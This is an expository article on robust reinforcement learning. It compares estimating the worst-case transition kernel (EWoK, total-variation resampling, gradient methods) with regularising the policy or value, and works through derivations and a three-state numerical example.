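# Estimating the Worst-Case Transition Kernel in Robust Reinforcement Learning, Compared with Regularising the Policy or the Value

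## Robust decision processes and two places to add robustness

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to receive more. Robust reinforcement learning is for cases where the training environment differs from the one in which the agent is used. For example, a robot's controller usually learns in a simulator, and no simulator models friction, wear and sensor delay exactly. A robust method searches for a controller that still performs well when the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones by a bounded amount.

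There are two main ways to build a robust reinforcement learning method. One estimates the change in dynamics that would most reduce the agent's return and trains an ordinary algorithm on the changed dynamics. The other keeps the simulator unchanged and adds a penalty to the learning rule. Both start from the robust Markov decision process.

### The ordinary decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition kernel P(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it always picks the same action in that state. A reward t steps ahead has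 weight γᵗ, where the discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1 makes later rewards count for less.

The value function v(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards under the policy, and the return J(π,P) is the average of v over the starting states. The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next:

v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') ]

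This equation also gives an algorithm. Substituting any guess for v into the right-hand side produces a new guess, which can be substituted in turn. Each substitution is called a Bellman update, and with a maximum over actions in place of the average over π, repeated updates find the optimal values. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the update is a contraction, meaning that each round multiplies the largest gap between two guesses by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce the error to about half a percent of its initial size or less. In an ordinary MDP, some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

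### What a small simulator error can do

*First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which being optimal in the simulator is worth very little. The paper uses costs, which are restated here as rewards. The agent can go right and collect a reward of 1 immediately, or go left down a long corridor to a single reward at the far end, worth 1.01 after discounting. The corridor is safe in the simulator, so going left is optimal there, but by only 0.01.

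If each of k−1 steps in the corridor instead succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise drops the agent into a dead end, going left is worth 1.01 × 0.99ᵏ⁻¹, or about 0.37 for k = 101. Going right is still worth 1, so an agent that always goes right gives up 0.01 in the simulator and loses nothing in deployment. Li and colleagues attribute the fragility to sparse reward, because the return depends on a single distant reward and small errors along the way multiply.

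### The robust objective

The robust formulation replaces the single kernel with a set of them. Write P̄ for the nominal kernel, the one in the training environment, and U for the uncertainty set, the kernels against which the policy must hold up. U is usually a ball of radius β around P̄. The objective is

max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π,P) ]

This can be read as a game in which the agent commits to a policy, then an adversary picks the kernel in U that gives this policy its lowest return. With β = 0, the adversary has no choice and the problem is an ordinary MDP. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, gave the theory its standard form in 2005, though *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces robust MDPs back to 1973.

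When the kernel is estimated from data, the size of U corresponds to a confidence level. If U contains the true kernel with probability 95%, then the robust policy's true return is at least its worst-case return over U with probability at least 95%.

Without further restrictions on U, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Even the adversary's half is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors, which starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the NP-hard question of whether a directed graph has a tour that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Each of the n vertices becomes a state, the agent has only one action, and the reward is 1 at the starting vertex and 0 elsewhere. U contains every transition matrix that uses only the graph's edges and whose rows and columns each sum to 1.

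The adversary does best by keeping the agent away from the start for as long as possible. The column condition caps the average time between visits at n steps, and because of discounting, the return is lowest when the agent goes back to the start exactly every n steps. The worst-case return therefore equals 1/(1−γⁿ) exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, so a fast method for evaluating this one policy would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

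The set U in this proof is convex, so convexity alone doesn't make the problem easy. The problem is hard because the column condition ties together the transitions out of different states. (The usual citation for hardness with convex sets is Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), for example in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025).)

### Rectangularity

Finding the best policy for a fixed kernel is easy, while finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy is hard, even though the two enter the value function in almost the same way. Grand-Clément explains this by the sets they come from. A policy's action in each state can be chosen independently of its actions in other states, but a general set U does not allow a kernel's transition probabilities to be chosen separately for each state.

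Rectangularity is the assumption that the adversary can choose transitions independently across states or state-action pairs. An uncertainty set U is s-rectangular if the choice for each state is independent of the choices for other states. It is sa-rectangular if the choice for each state-action pair is independent of the others, so that U is a product of separate sets U_sa, such as one small ball around each distribution P̄(·|s,a). The sa-rectangular case is older. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to s-rectangular sets, and *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) credits them with a polynomial-time method for s-rectangular sets.

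With a rectangular set, the adversary's problem is itself an MDP. In each state the adversary's "action" is a choice of transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. All the machinery of the Bellman update carries over, and for an sa-rectangular set it gives the robust Bellman operator

(Tv)(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ min over P in U_sa of Σ_s' P(s') v(s') ]

To evaluate a fixed policy, we replace the maximum with an average over π. The operator is a contraction with the same factor γ, so repeated updates converge as fast per round as in an ordinary MDP. Each round takes more computation because of the inner minimum, but this involves one state-action pair at a time and has an objective linear in P, so it is a routine problem when the set is convex. Chen and colleagues show that for two common kinds of ball (total-variation and χ²) the problem reduces to a search over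 a single number.

The choice between the two kinds of rectangularity matters, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. It has γ = 1/2 and a single state in which the agent's action matters. The first action ends the episode with probability p and gives a reward of 1 when it does. The second ends it with probability 1−p and gives a reward of 2. If the episode doesn't end, the agent stays in the same state and gets no reward. The adversary picks p. An agent that always plays the first action gets 0 because the adversary sets p = 0, and one that always plays the second gets 0 because the adversary sets p = 1. But an agent that plays the first action with probability √3−1, about 0.73, gets an expected return of about 0.85 whatever p is.

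The best policy against an s-rectangular set may therefore have to randomise. If the adversary can instead choose the two ending probabilities separately, the set becomes sa-rectangular. The adversary then sets both to zero, and every policy earns nothing. Deterministic policies are enough for sa-rectangular sets, which is convenient, but only because the adversary is stronger.

Convexity still matters in the s-rectangular case. If the adversary has only two kernels to choose from, an agent with memory can try an action, see from the result which kernel it faces, and exploit that from then on. Making the set of kernels convex removes the advantage of memory, so some stationary policy is optimal. For sa-rectangular sets, stationary policies are enough even without convexity.

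Rectangularity restricts what one can model. A wrong friction coefficient shifts the transitions in every state together, and a rectangular set wide enough to cover those shifts also contains combinations of transitions that no single coefficient could produce. The assumption can't be relaxed much without losing the Bellman update. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that any non-rectangular set that still permits a fixed-point equation of this kind is equivalent, for evaluating and optimising policies, to some rectangular one.

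### The worst kernel

For a given policy π, a worst kernel is any kernel in U that minimises J(π,P). If U is closed, at least one exists, and there may be several. If U is sa-rectangular, a worst kernel at each state-action pair is the distribution in U_sa with the lowest expected robust value of the next state. The robust value is the fixed point of the robust update for π.

Different policies have different worst kernels. In the two-action example, the worst p is 0 for one deterministic policy and 1 for the other. An algorithm that estimates the worst kernel therefore has to keep revising its estimate as the policy changes.

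At any moment, though, the worst kernel assigns probabilities to next states like any other kernel. Li and colleagues prove for sa-rectangular sets that the robust value of a policy equals its ordinary value under its worst kernel. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, conclude from this that any non-robust learning algorithm can train on the worst kernel.

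That conclusion needs care when the kernel is held fixed. At the solution of the two-action example, the adversary's p is also about 0.73, and at that p both actions have the same value. An ordinary algorithm could therefore select either action as optimal and return a policy that guarantees only 0. The example shows why training against a fixed worst-case kernel is weaker than solving the robust problem, but it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, because it is s-rectangular and they assume sa-rectangularity.

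### One training step

Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms never handle the kernel as a table of probabilities. They see samples from it, one step at a time:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy.
2. The simulator draws a next state s' from P̄(·|s,a) and returns it with the reward r.
3. The agent stores (s, a, r, s') in a buffer.
4. The learning algorithm takes stored steps from the buffer, moves its estimate of v(s) towards the target r + γv(s'), and shifts the policy towards actions that lead to higher values.

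Robustness can enter at step 2 or at step 4.

Kernel estimation works at step 2. It changes which next state the agent receives, so that the samples in the buffer look as if they came from the worst kernel, and leaves the update unchanged. EWoK, a method by Wang and colleagues, does this by drawing several candidate next states and favouring the low-value ones.

Regularisation works at step 4. The next state comes from P̄ as usual, but the update subtracts a penalty. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form as the ordinary Bellman update minus a term Ω, which can depend on the policy, the value function, or both.

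### Uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions

What is uncertain determines which of these Ω has to depend on. So far the rewards have been known and the transitions uncertain, but an adversary can also alter the rewards, which is an easier problem. The return is a sum of rewards weighted by the policy's occupancy measure, here the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there. An error in a reward changes the return by the error times its weight, whereas an error in a transition probability changes the weights themselves, at that state and everywhere downstream, as in the corridor. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls kernel uncertainty "much more challenging" for this class of problems.

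Derman and colleagues show that a penalty on the policy alone, such as the entropy bonus in many popular algorithms, protects only against changed rewards. Protecting against changed transitions requires a penalty that also involves the value function. For an agent trained in a simulator, protection against changed transitions is usually what matters because, as Li and colleagues point out, the designer mostly chooses the reward but does not control the real environment's dynamics.

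### A three-state example

We can compare the two interventions numerically using a single state-action pair. Suppose it has three possible next states, whose values stay fixed during one update.

| Next state | Value | Nominal probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0.7 |
| B | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 |

The nominal expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 8, so an ordinary Bellman update would use r + 8γ. An adversary that can choose any distribution in a ball around these probabilities will shift weight from A towards C, lowering the expected value below 8 by an amount that depends on the ball's radius and shape. Kernel estimation must produce next states whose average value is that lower number, while regularisation must estimate how much to subtract from 8.

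## Simulating the worst kernel by resampling next states

EWoK, the method that draws several candidate next states and favours the low-value ones, is short for "Estimates the Worst Kernel". Wang and colleagues put it forward as an alternative to methods that regularise the policy or value updates. They object that those methods depend on particular learning algorithms and lack tests in high-dimensional environments. (The version that Wang and colleagues published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning has Uri Gadot as first author, so citations may begin with either name.)

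When the uncertainty set is a ball defined by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, we can derive exactly how much more often EWoK should choose the low-value candidates.

### The worst kernel in a KL ball

The KL divergence measures how far a distribution P is from the nominal distribution P̄:

KL(P‖P̄) = Σ_s' P(s') ln( P(s') / P̄(s') )

KL(P‖P̄) is zero when the two kernels are equal and grows as P puts more weight on states that are rare under P̄. It is infinite if P gives any probability to a state that P̄ never produces. An adversary confined to a KL ball can therefore change how often each next state occurs, but can't introduce new ones. This is why resampling the simulator's own output can imitate the adversary, and why EWoK has no effect when the simulator is deterministic.

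The robust MDP literature first used KL balls to describe estimation error. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that separate intervals around each transition probability describe statistical error poorly and lead to very conservative policies, and propose KL bounds instead. They allow the two arguments of the KL divergence in either order. EWoK uses KL(P‖P̄), with the adversary's distribution first, and its exponential weights depend on that order. If the arguments were swapped, the derivation below would multiply each nominal probability by a factor proportional to 1/(v(s') + c), for some constant c.

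Suppose the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, with a KL ball of radius β around each P̄(·|s,a), and let v be the robust value of the current policy. To find the worst kernel at each state-action pair, the adversary has to

minimise Σ_s' P(s') v(s'), subject to KL(P‖P̄) ≤ β and Σ_s' P(s') = 1.

Lagrange multipliers turn the two constraints into terms of the objective. Write κ ≥ 0 for the multiplier on the KL constraint and μ for the multiplier on the sum:

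L = Σ P(s') v(s') + κ [ Σ P(s') ln( P(s')/P̄(s') ) − β ] + μ [ Σ P(s') − 1 ]

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each P(s') is zero:

v(s') + κ [ ln( P(s')/P̄(s') ) + 1 ] + μ = 0

Solving for P(s') gives P̄(s') exp( −(v(s') + κ + μ)/κ ). The quantity κ + μ is the same for every next state, so we can rename −(κ + μ) as ω and get

P(s'|s,a) = P̄(s'|s,a) exp( −(v(s') − ω)/κ )

The derivation did not require the probabilities to be non-negative, but the exponential satisfies this condition automatically. The solution is a global minimum because the objective is linear in P and the KL divergence is convex in P.

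Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the same problem for general distributions, including continuous ones, and find one extra condition. In this setting, the average of exp(−v/κ) under P̄ must be finite for some κ. If the values have a heavy lower tail, the adversary can drive the expected value to minus infinity with any positive radius. Bounded rewards and a discount factor below one rule this out by keeping v bounded.

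### The threshold ω and the temperature κ

A next state whose value equals the threshold ω keeps its nominal probability. States with lower values become more likely, and states with higher values become less likely. The temperature κ sets how sharply the probabilities change with distance from ω. When κ is large, the exponential stays near 1 and the kernel barely changes, whereas a small κ puts nearly all the probability on the lowest-value states.

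Both depend on the state-action pair. Once κ is known, ω follows from the requirement that the probabilities sum to one:

ω = −κ ln Σ_s' P̄(s') exp( −v(s')/κ )

There is also a relation between ω, κ and β. Taking logarithms of the worst-kernel formula gives ln(P/P̄) = (ω − v)/κ. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity under P, so it equals (ω − E_P[v])/κ. The adversary normally uses its whole allowance, which makes the divergence equal to β, and therefore

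ω = E_P[v] + βκ

Neither β nor κ is negative, so ω is at least the expected value under the worst kernel. It is also at most the expected value under the nominal kernel. To see this, start from the fact that the factors exp(−(v − ω)/κ) average to 1 under P̄. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so exp(−(E_P̄[v] − ω)/κ) ≤ 1, which means ω ≤ E_P̄[v]. The threshold lies between the two expected values:

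E_P[v] ≤ ω ≤ E_P̄[v]

Finding κ for a given β takes a search, but only over one number. Rearranging the relation above, the worst expected value is ω − βκ, and convex duality says that the right κ is the one that makes this quantity largest:

min over the ball of E_P[v] = max over κ ≥ 0 of [ −κ ln Σ_s' P̄(s') exp( −v(s')/κ ) − βκ ]

Nilim and El Ghaoui solve their one-variable problem by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the answer, and conclude that robustness adds practically no computation. But their method needs the complete list of nominal probabilities, and a physics simulator usually supplies only samples.

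The exponential formula stops applying when the ball is very large. Putting all the probability on the lowest-value next state has a KL divergence of ln(1/p), where p is that state's nominal probability. If β is larger than this, the adversary leaves part of its allowance unused because it can do no more harm. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, show that the task becomes "worst-path" reinforcement learning once β reaches ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. The worst case then depends only on which next states are possible, not on how probable they are. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/p_min and no longer depends on the required accuracy, because the learner only has to see each possible next state.

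### The three-state example

The three next states A, B and C have values 10, 5 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With κ = 5, the factors exp(−v/κ) are about 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying them by the nominal probabilities gives 0.0947, 0.0736 and 0.1, which add up to 0.2683. Dividing by this sum gives worst-kernel probabilities of 0.353 for A, 0.274 for B and 0.373 for C.

The expected value falls from 8 to 0.353 × 10 + 0.274 × 5 = 4.90. The threshold is ω = −5 ln 0.2683 = 6.58, which lies between 4.90 and 8 as it should. The KL divergence is (6.58 − 4.90)/5 = 0.335, so κ = 5 is the right temperature for a ball of radius 0.335. State A loses about half its probability because its value is above the threshold, while state C, whose value is far below it, becomes 3.7 times as likely.

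Other temperatures correspond to other radii:

| κ | ω | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected value | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very large | 8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.36 | 0.538 | 0.253 | 0.209 | 6.64 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 6.58 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 4.90 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 4.22 | 0.039 | 0.136 | 0.826 | 1.07 | 1.58 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

At κ = 10 and κ = 5, state B's value of 5 is below the threshold ω, so the adversary makes B more likely than its nominal probability of 0.2. At κ = 2, ω has dropped to 4.22, and B becomes less likely because moving probability from B to C now does more harm than moving it to B. The last row uses the largest useful ball, with radius ln 10 = 2.30.

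### The algorithm, line by line

EWoK takes two settings, the number of draws N and the temperature κ, which it uses for every state-action pair. It starts with an arbitrary policy, an arbitrary value estimate v and an empty buffer. Each step then goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy.
2. The simulator draws N next states s¹, …, sᴺ from P̄(·|s,a), all starting from the same s and a.
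3. EWoK picks one of them, with probability proportional to exp( −(v(sⁱ) − m)/κ ), where m is the average of v over the N draws.
4. The buffer stores s, a and the chosen next state, and the agent continues from there.
5. Any non-robust learning algorithm updates the policy and v from the buffer.

Drawing from P̄ and then choosing in proportion to exp(−v/κ) approximates the product P̄ exp(−v/κ), so the algorithm never needs the nominal probabilities themselves.

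Line 3 uses m where the formula for the worst kernel has ω. The choice of m doesn't affect the result, because subtracting any constant m multiplies every weight by the same factor, exp(m/κ), which cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. Wang and colleagues instead justify the replacement with the bounds above, because the draws come from the nominal kernel and their average therefore approximates the upper bound on ω.

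Suppose the five draws in the three-state example are A, A, B, A and C. Without subtracting the mean, the weights are 0.135 for each A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C, and the chance of picking C is 1/1.774 = 0.564. Subtracting the mean value of the draws, 7, changes the weights to 0.549, 1.492 and 4.055, and the chance of picking C is 4.055/7.193, which is again 0.564. Subtracting the mean is still useful in code because, with values near 100 and κ = 0.2, exp(−v/κ) is around 10⁻²¹⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

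The formula requires the robust value of the policy, and v is far from it at the start of training. But the learner trains v on resampled transitions, so v moves towards the value under the estimated kernel, and this improves the next estimate of the kernel. Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem is about this loop.

### What a finite number of draws can do

EWoK matches the worst-kernel formula exactly only as the number of draws approaches infinity. In the three-state example, five draws include state C at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The other 59% of the time, EWoK cannot select C at any temperature.

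The same sampling step occurs in work on language models, where the usual aim is to favour high-reward responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the reward. With r = −v and λ = κ, this is EWoK's resampling step, so the paper's results carry over. One of them gives the exact distribution of the chosen item. Writing w(s') for exp(−v(s')/κ) and W for the total weight of the other N − 1 draws, it is

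P_N(s') = P̄(s') × E[ N w(s') / ( w(s') + W ) ]

The ratio w/(w + W) is never more than 1, so no state's probability can rise more than N-fold. The KL divergence from P̄ is an average of ln(P_N/P̄), so it can't exceed ln N, or 1.61 for five draws. Applied to the three-state example with κ = 5, the formula gives the following figures, which are a fresh calculation and do not come from Wang and colleagues:

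| Draws N | Chance that C is among them | Average value of the chosen state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 8.00 |
| 2 | 19% | 7.10 |
| 5 | 41% | 6.03 |
| 10 | 65% | 5.50 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 4.90 |

With five draws, the adversary lowers the expected value by about 2, while the formula gives a reduction of about 3.1. The KL divergence is 0.146, less than half of the intended 0.335. A smaller κ can make up the difference here, but the number of draws limits how far the value can fall. When κ is near 0, the adversary always takes the worst of the five draws, which gives an average value of 3.79, the lowest possible at any temperature.

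The ln N cap is loose. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* cites recent proofs that picking the best of n draws changes the distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.81 for n = 5. A softer choice changes it less. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) give ln m as the KL divergence for taking the minimum over m samples, and conclude that this violates the KL constraint unless the radius is at least ln m. Their figure compares the choice with the m samples already drawn. The divergence from the nominal kernel, averaged over all possible batches, is smaller because different batches have different worst members.

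A harsher adversary requires more draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, find that about exp(KL) samples from one distribution are necessary and sufficient to estimate averages under another. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, explains the lower bound by showing that any weighting of N samples can differ from equal weights by at most ln N in KL divergence, so N samples can't represent a target further away than that.

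For a radius of 0.335 the rule gives 1.4 draws, but the table shows that two draws are far from accurate, so the rule is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. For a radius of 5 it gives about 150 simulator calls per step, which is a real obstacle. The rule doesn't depend on the number of states, which is encouraging for large problems.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the error, measured as the KL divergence between the target and the N-draw distribution, falls in proportion to 1/N, and that no better rate is possible in general. If the values of the next states span a range R, the divergence is at most sinh²(R/2κ)/N. With R = 10, this is 1.4/N for κ = 5 but about 5,500/N for κ = 1. The second figure is a worst case over all distributions with that range, and the error in the three-state example is far smaller because its worst state has a probability of 0.1.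 The bound matters when the dangerous outcome is rare, since at a low temperature N must exceed 1/p for an outcome of probability p to show up reliably.

EWoK has this cap because it only chooses among states it has drawn. The resampling method for total-variation balls in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no such cap, because it sometimes replaces the drawn state with the lowest-value state.

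### The convergence theorem

Wang and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version of the loop. The policy π stays fixed. The first kernel P₀ is the nominal one, and v_n is the exact value of π under the kernel P_n. The next kernel is the worst one in the ball when v_n takes the place of the unknown robust value:

P_{n+1}(s'|s,a) = P̄(s'|s,a) exp( −(v_n(s') − ω_n)/κ_n )

Let v_U be the robust value of π. The theorem states that

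max over s of | v_n(s) − v_U(s) | ≤ γⁿ × max over s of | v₀(s) − v_U(s) |

Each round multiplies the bound on the error by γ, the same rate as an ordinary Bellman update.

The kernel P_{n+1} minimises the expected value of v_n at every state-action pair, so switching to it can't raise the policy's value in any state, and v_{n+1} ≤ v_n. A Bellman update under P_{n+1} leaves v_{n+1} unchanged. The same update applied to v_n gives a result at least as large, and this result is the robust update Tv_n because P_{n+1} is the minimiser for v_n. So v_{n+1} ≤ Tv_n. The robust value satisfies v_U = Tv_U, and T is a contraction, so Tv_n exceeds v_U by at most γ times the largest gap between v_n and v_U. The value v_{n+1} also can't be below v_U, since no kernel in the ball gives a lower value.

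The adversary in effect runs policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs, with transition probabilities as its choices. It alternates between computing the exact value of its current choices and improving them.

The practical algorithm departs from these conditions. The theorem assumes a fixed policy, whereas the agent's policy changes during training, so the theorem does not show whether the policy reaches the robust optimum. The algorithm also uses a neural network's approximate v instead of the exact v_n, and N draws instead of the exact kernel. In the theorem, κ_n and ω_n are recomputed in every round for every state-action pair to keep the ball's radius at β, but EWoK keeps κ constant, so its effective radius changes with the values.

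A fixed radius is possible in practice. Kim and Sreenath have a small network predict a temperature for each state and action, then correct the prediction by bisection so that the reweighted samples match the KL budget. They also show that an error of size δ in the temperature changes the robust update only in proportion to δ², because the correct temperature maximises the dual objective, where its slope is zero.

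### The cliff-walking test

Wang and colleagues first test EWoK on a grid small enough to compute the right answer. The agent must walk past a cliff to reach a goal. It receives a reward of -1 for every step, 100 for reaching the goal, and -10 for falling off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The standard version of this task is deterministic, so they add randomness. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9, in the opposite direction with probability 0.02, and to each side with probability 0.04.

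The uncertainty set is a KL ball with β = 0.4. The reference solution is the best policy under a worst kernel constructed directly, by giving the move that brings the agent closer to the cliff the highest probability the ball allows at each state-action pair. EWoK has access only to samples from the nominal kernel. It runs on top of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each state-action pair, with N = 5, κ = 0.4, γ = 0.8, a learning rate of 0.01 and 20,000 episodes.

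Under the nominal kernel, the best policy walks right along the edge despite the small chance of falling. Under the worst kernel, the best policy tends to keep away from the edge, and EWoK learns a policy that closely resembles it. Wang and colleagues show the match in plots of values and actions but don't quantify the difference, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

When the agent walks right along the edge, it slips towards the cliff with a nominal probability of 4%. A KL ball of radius 0.4 lets the adversary raise this to about 31%. With five draws, the slip appears among the candidates only 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18%, of the time, so EWoK can't make the agent fall more often than that. This limit comes from the number of draws. The temperature, κ = 0.4, is already low enough that the algorithm almost always passes on the worst of the five candidates, because neighbouring squares near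 the goal differ in value by roughly 20.

The agent in this test therefore trained against a noticeably milder adversary at the edge than the reference solution's, and still learned to stay away. This supports the method on this task, where a fall is penalised heavily enough that 18% and 31% can lead to much the same route. It is weaker evidence that EWoK recovers the worst kernel, or that β = 0.4 describes the robustness the agent acquired.

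## Other ways to find a worst kernel

EWoK needs a simulator that can draw several next states from the same state and action, and its weights are correct only for a KL ball. Other methods avoid one or both of these restrictions. They redirect individual samples, follow the gradient of the return with respect to the kernel, train a second agent to choose the dynamics, or reweight a collection of dynamics models.

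### Redirecting high-value next states

The total-variation distance between two distributions, ½ Σ |P(s') − P̄(s')|, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a total-variation ball of radius β, the adversary can therefore move up to β of the probability. It does the most harm by moving it from the highest-value next states to the state with the lowest value anywhere in the environment.

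*Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a rule for single samples. Let s_min be the lowest-value state, and let τ be the value at which the top share β of the nominal distribution begins:

P̄( v(s') > τ ) < β ≤ P̄( v(s') ≥ τ )

The rule keeps the next state returned by the simulator if its value is below τ and replaces it with s_min if its value is above τ. If the value equals τ, the rule makes this replacement with the probability needed to bring the total probability moved to exactly β.

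In the three-state example, suppose C has the lowest value of all states and β = 0.2. State A alone has probability 0.7, so τ = 10, and the rule replaces A with C 29% of the time (0.2/0.7) when A comes up. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the expected value falls from 8 to 6. The rule leaves B's nominal probability unchanged, whereas the KL adversary changes all three probabilities.

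If the environment also contains a state D with value −5, which this action never leads to in the simulator, the rule sends the probability to D and the expected value falls to 5. A KL ball rules this out. Total-variation resampling therefore works even when the simulator is deterministic, but it may train the agent against jumps that no change in the physics could produce.

The learner doesn't know P̄, so it has to estimate τ from data. Its input is a single stream of transitions from a fixed policy. A small error in τ can matter a lot, because the probability above a threshold changes in jumps: in the example, moving the threshold from just above 10 to just below it adds 0.7 to the probability above it. The algorithm therefore keeps a lower threshold τ_L and an upper threshold τ_R for each state-action pair and randomises between them. It runs in stages, with v_k the value estimate at the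 end of stage k. Each step of stage k goes as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the simulator returns a next state s'.
2. The algorithm picks a surrogate next state, using v_{k−2} and the thresholds from the previous stage. It keeps s' if the value is at most τ_L, uses s_min if the value is above τ_R, and in between uses s_min with probability p.
3. The estimate Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s, moves towards r plus γ times the surrogate's value under v_{k−2}.
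4. The algorithm also records whether v_{k−1}(s') lies above the midpoint of a new threshold interval. After a set number of records for the pair, it raises τ_L to the midpoint if the recorded share is at least β, and lowers τ_R to the midpoint if the share is at most β.

The substitution probability is p = (β − q_R)/(q_L − q_R), where q_L and q_R are the estimated probabilities of a value above τ_L and τ_R, respectively. The updates use a value function from two stages back because the thresholds for v_{k−1} are ready only when stage k ends. Keeping that function fixed also keeps the target of the threshold search from changing.

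The method outputs a robust Q-function. The surrogate state is used only in the update target, and the agent continues from the real s'. The method therefore doesn't need repeated draws or control over the simulator, and it could learn from a log of past transitions as long as the log covers every state and action.

With S states and A actions, the algorithm stores a few numbers per state-action pair, so its memory grows as SA. Storing an estimated kernel takes S²A numbers. For 10,000 states and 10 actions, the algorithm stores a few hundred thousand numbers, while an estimated kernel takes a billion.

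Up to logarithmic factors, the number of transitions that guarantees an error of at most ε in every entry of Q is

1/( μ_min ε² (1−γ)³ max{1−γ, β} ) + t_mix/( μ_min (1−γ) )

Here μ_min is the long-run share of the data that falls on the least-visited state-action pair, and t_mix is roughly the number of steps before the starting point stops affecting the trajectory. The corresponding bound for ordinary Q-learning has (1−γ)⁴ in the first denominator. Robustness therefore does not increase the bound, and it reduces the leading term once β exceeds 1−γ. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.2, the leading term is smaller by a factor of 20.

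Robust values are easier to estimate because they span a narrower range. The adversary can send the agent to s_min with probability β from every state, so good and bad states end up with similar values. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best and worst robust values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1−β)), which is about 4.8 for these numbers, compared with up to 100 without an adversary.

The leading term exceeds the best achievable rate by a factor of 1/(1−γ). Ordinary Q-learning has the same gap, and the paper conjectures that robust Q-learning can't avoid it. An earlier memory-efficient method for single trajectories, by Yang and coauthors in 2023, had a bound proportional to 1/(μ_min⁹ ε³), but that bound is for χ² balls, so the two aren't directly comparable. The main practical restriction of the newer method is that it relies on a table, because finding s_min means taking a minimum over all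 states, which is easy in a list but hard when each state is a camera image.

### Following the gradient of the return

A second approach treats the transition probabilities as parameters and adjusts them to lower the return. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Qiuhao Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) presents one version, double-loop robust policy gradient (DRPG). Its inputs are the nominal kernel, an uncertainty set and a starting policy. An inner loop searches for a worst kernel for the current policy, and an outer loop improves the policy under that kernel.

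The inner loop needs the derivative of the return with respect to each transition probability. Restated for rewards instead of the paper's costs, it is

∂J/∂P(s'|s,a) = 1/(1−γ) × d(s) × π(a|s) × ( r + γ v(s') )

where d is the policy's occupancy measure over states, scaled to sum to one. A transition matters more if the agent visits s often, if it usually takes action a there, and if the next state is valuable. The inner loop takes a small step against this gradient, then moves to the nearest kernel inside the uncertainty set. In the three-state example, a step that lowers A's probability by 0.1 leaves B's unchanged and raises C's by 0.1, so the expected value falls from 8 to 7. Many such steps approach the worst kernel.

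DRPG stops the inner loop once it finds a kernel whose return is within a tolerance ε_t of the worst. Running the loop to completion before every policy update would be wasteful, since the policy soon changes. DRPG tightens the tolerance over time, with ε_{t+1} ≤ γ ε_t, because errors that stayed large could make the policy updates cycle. With γ = 0.95, the tolerance is below 1% of its initial size after 100 policy updates.

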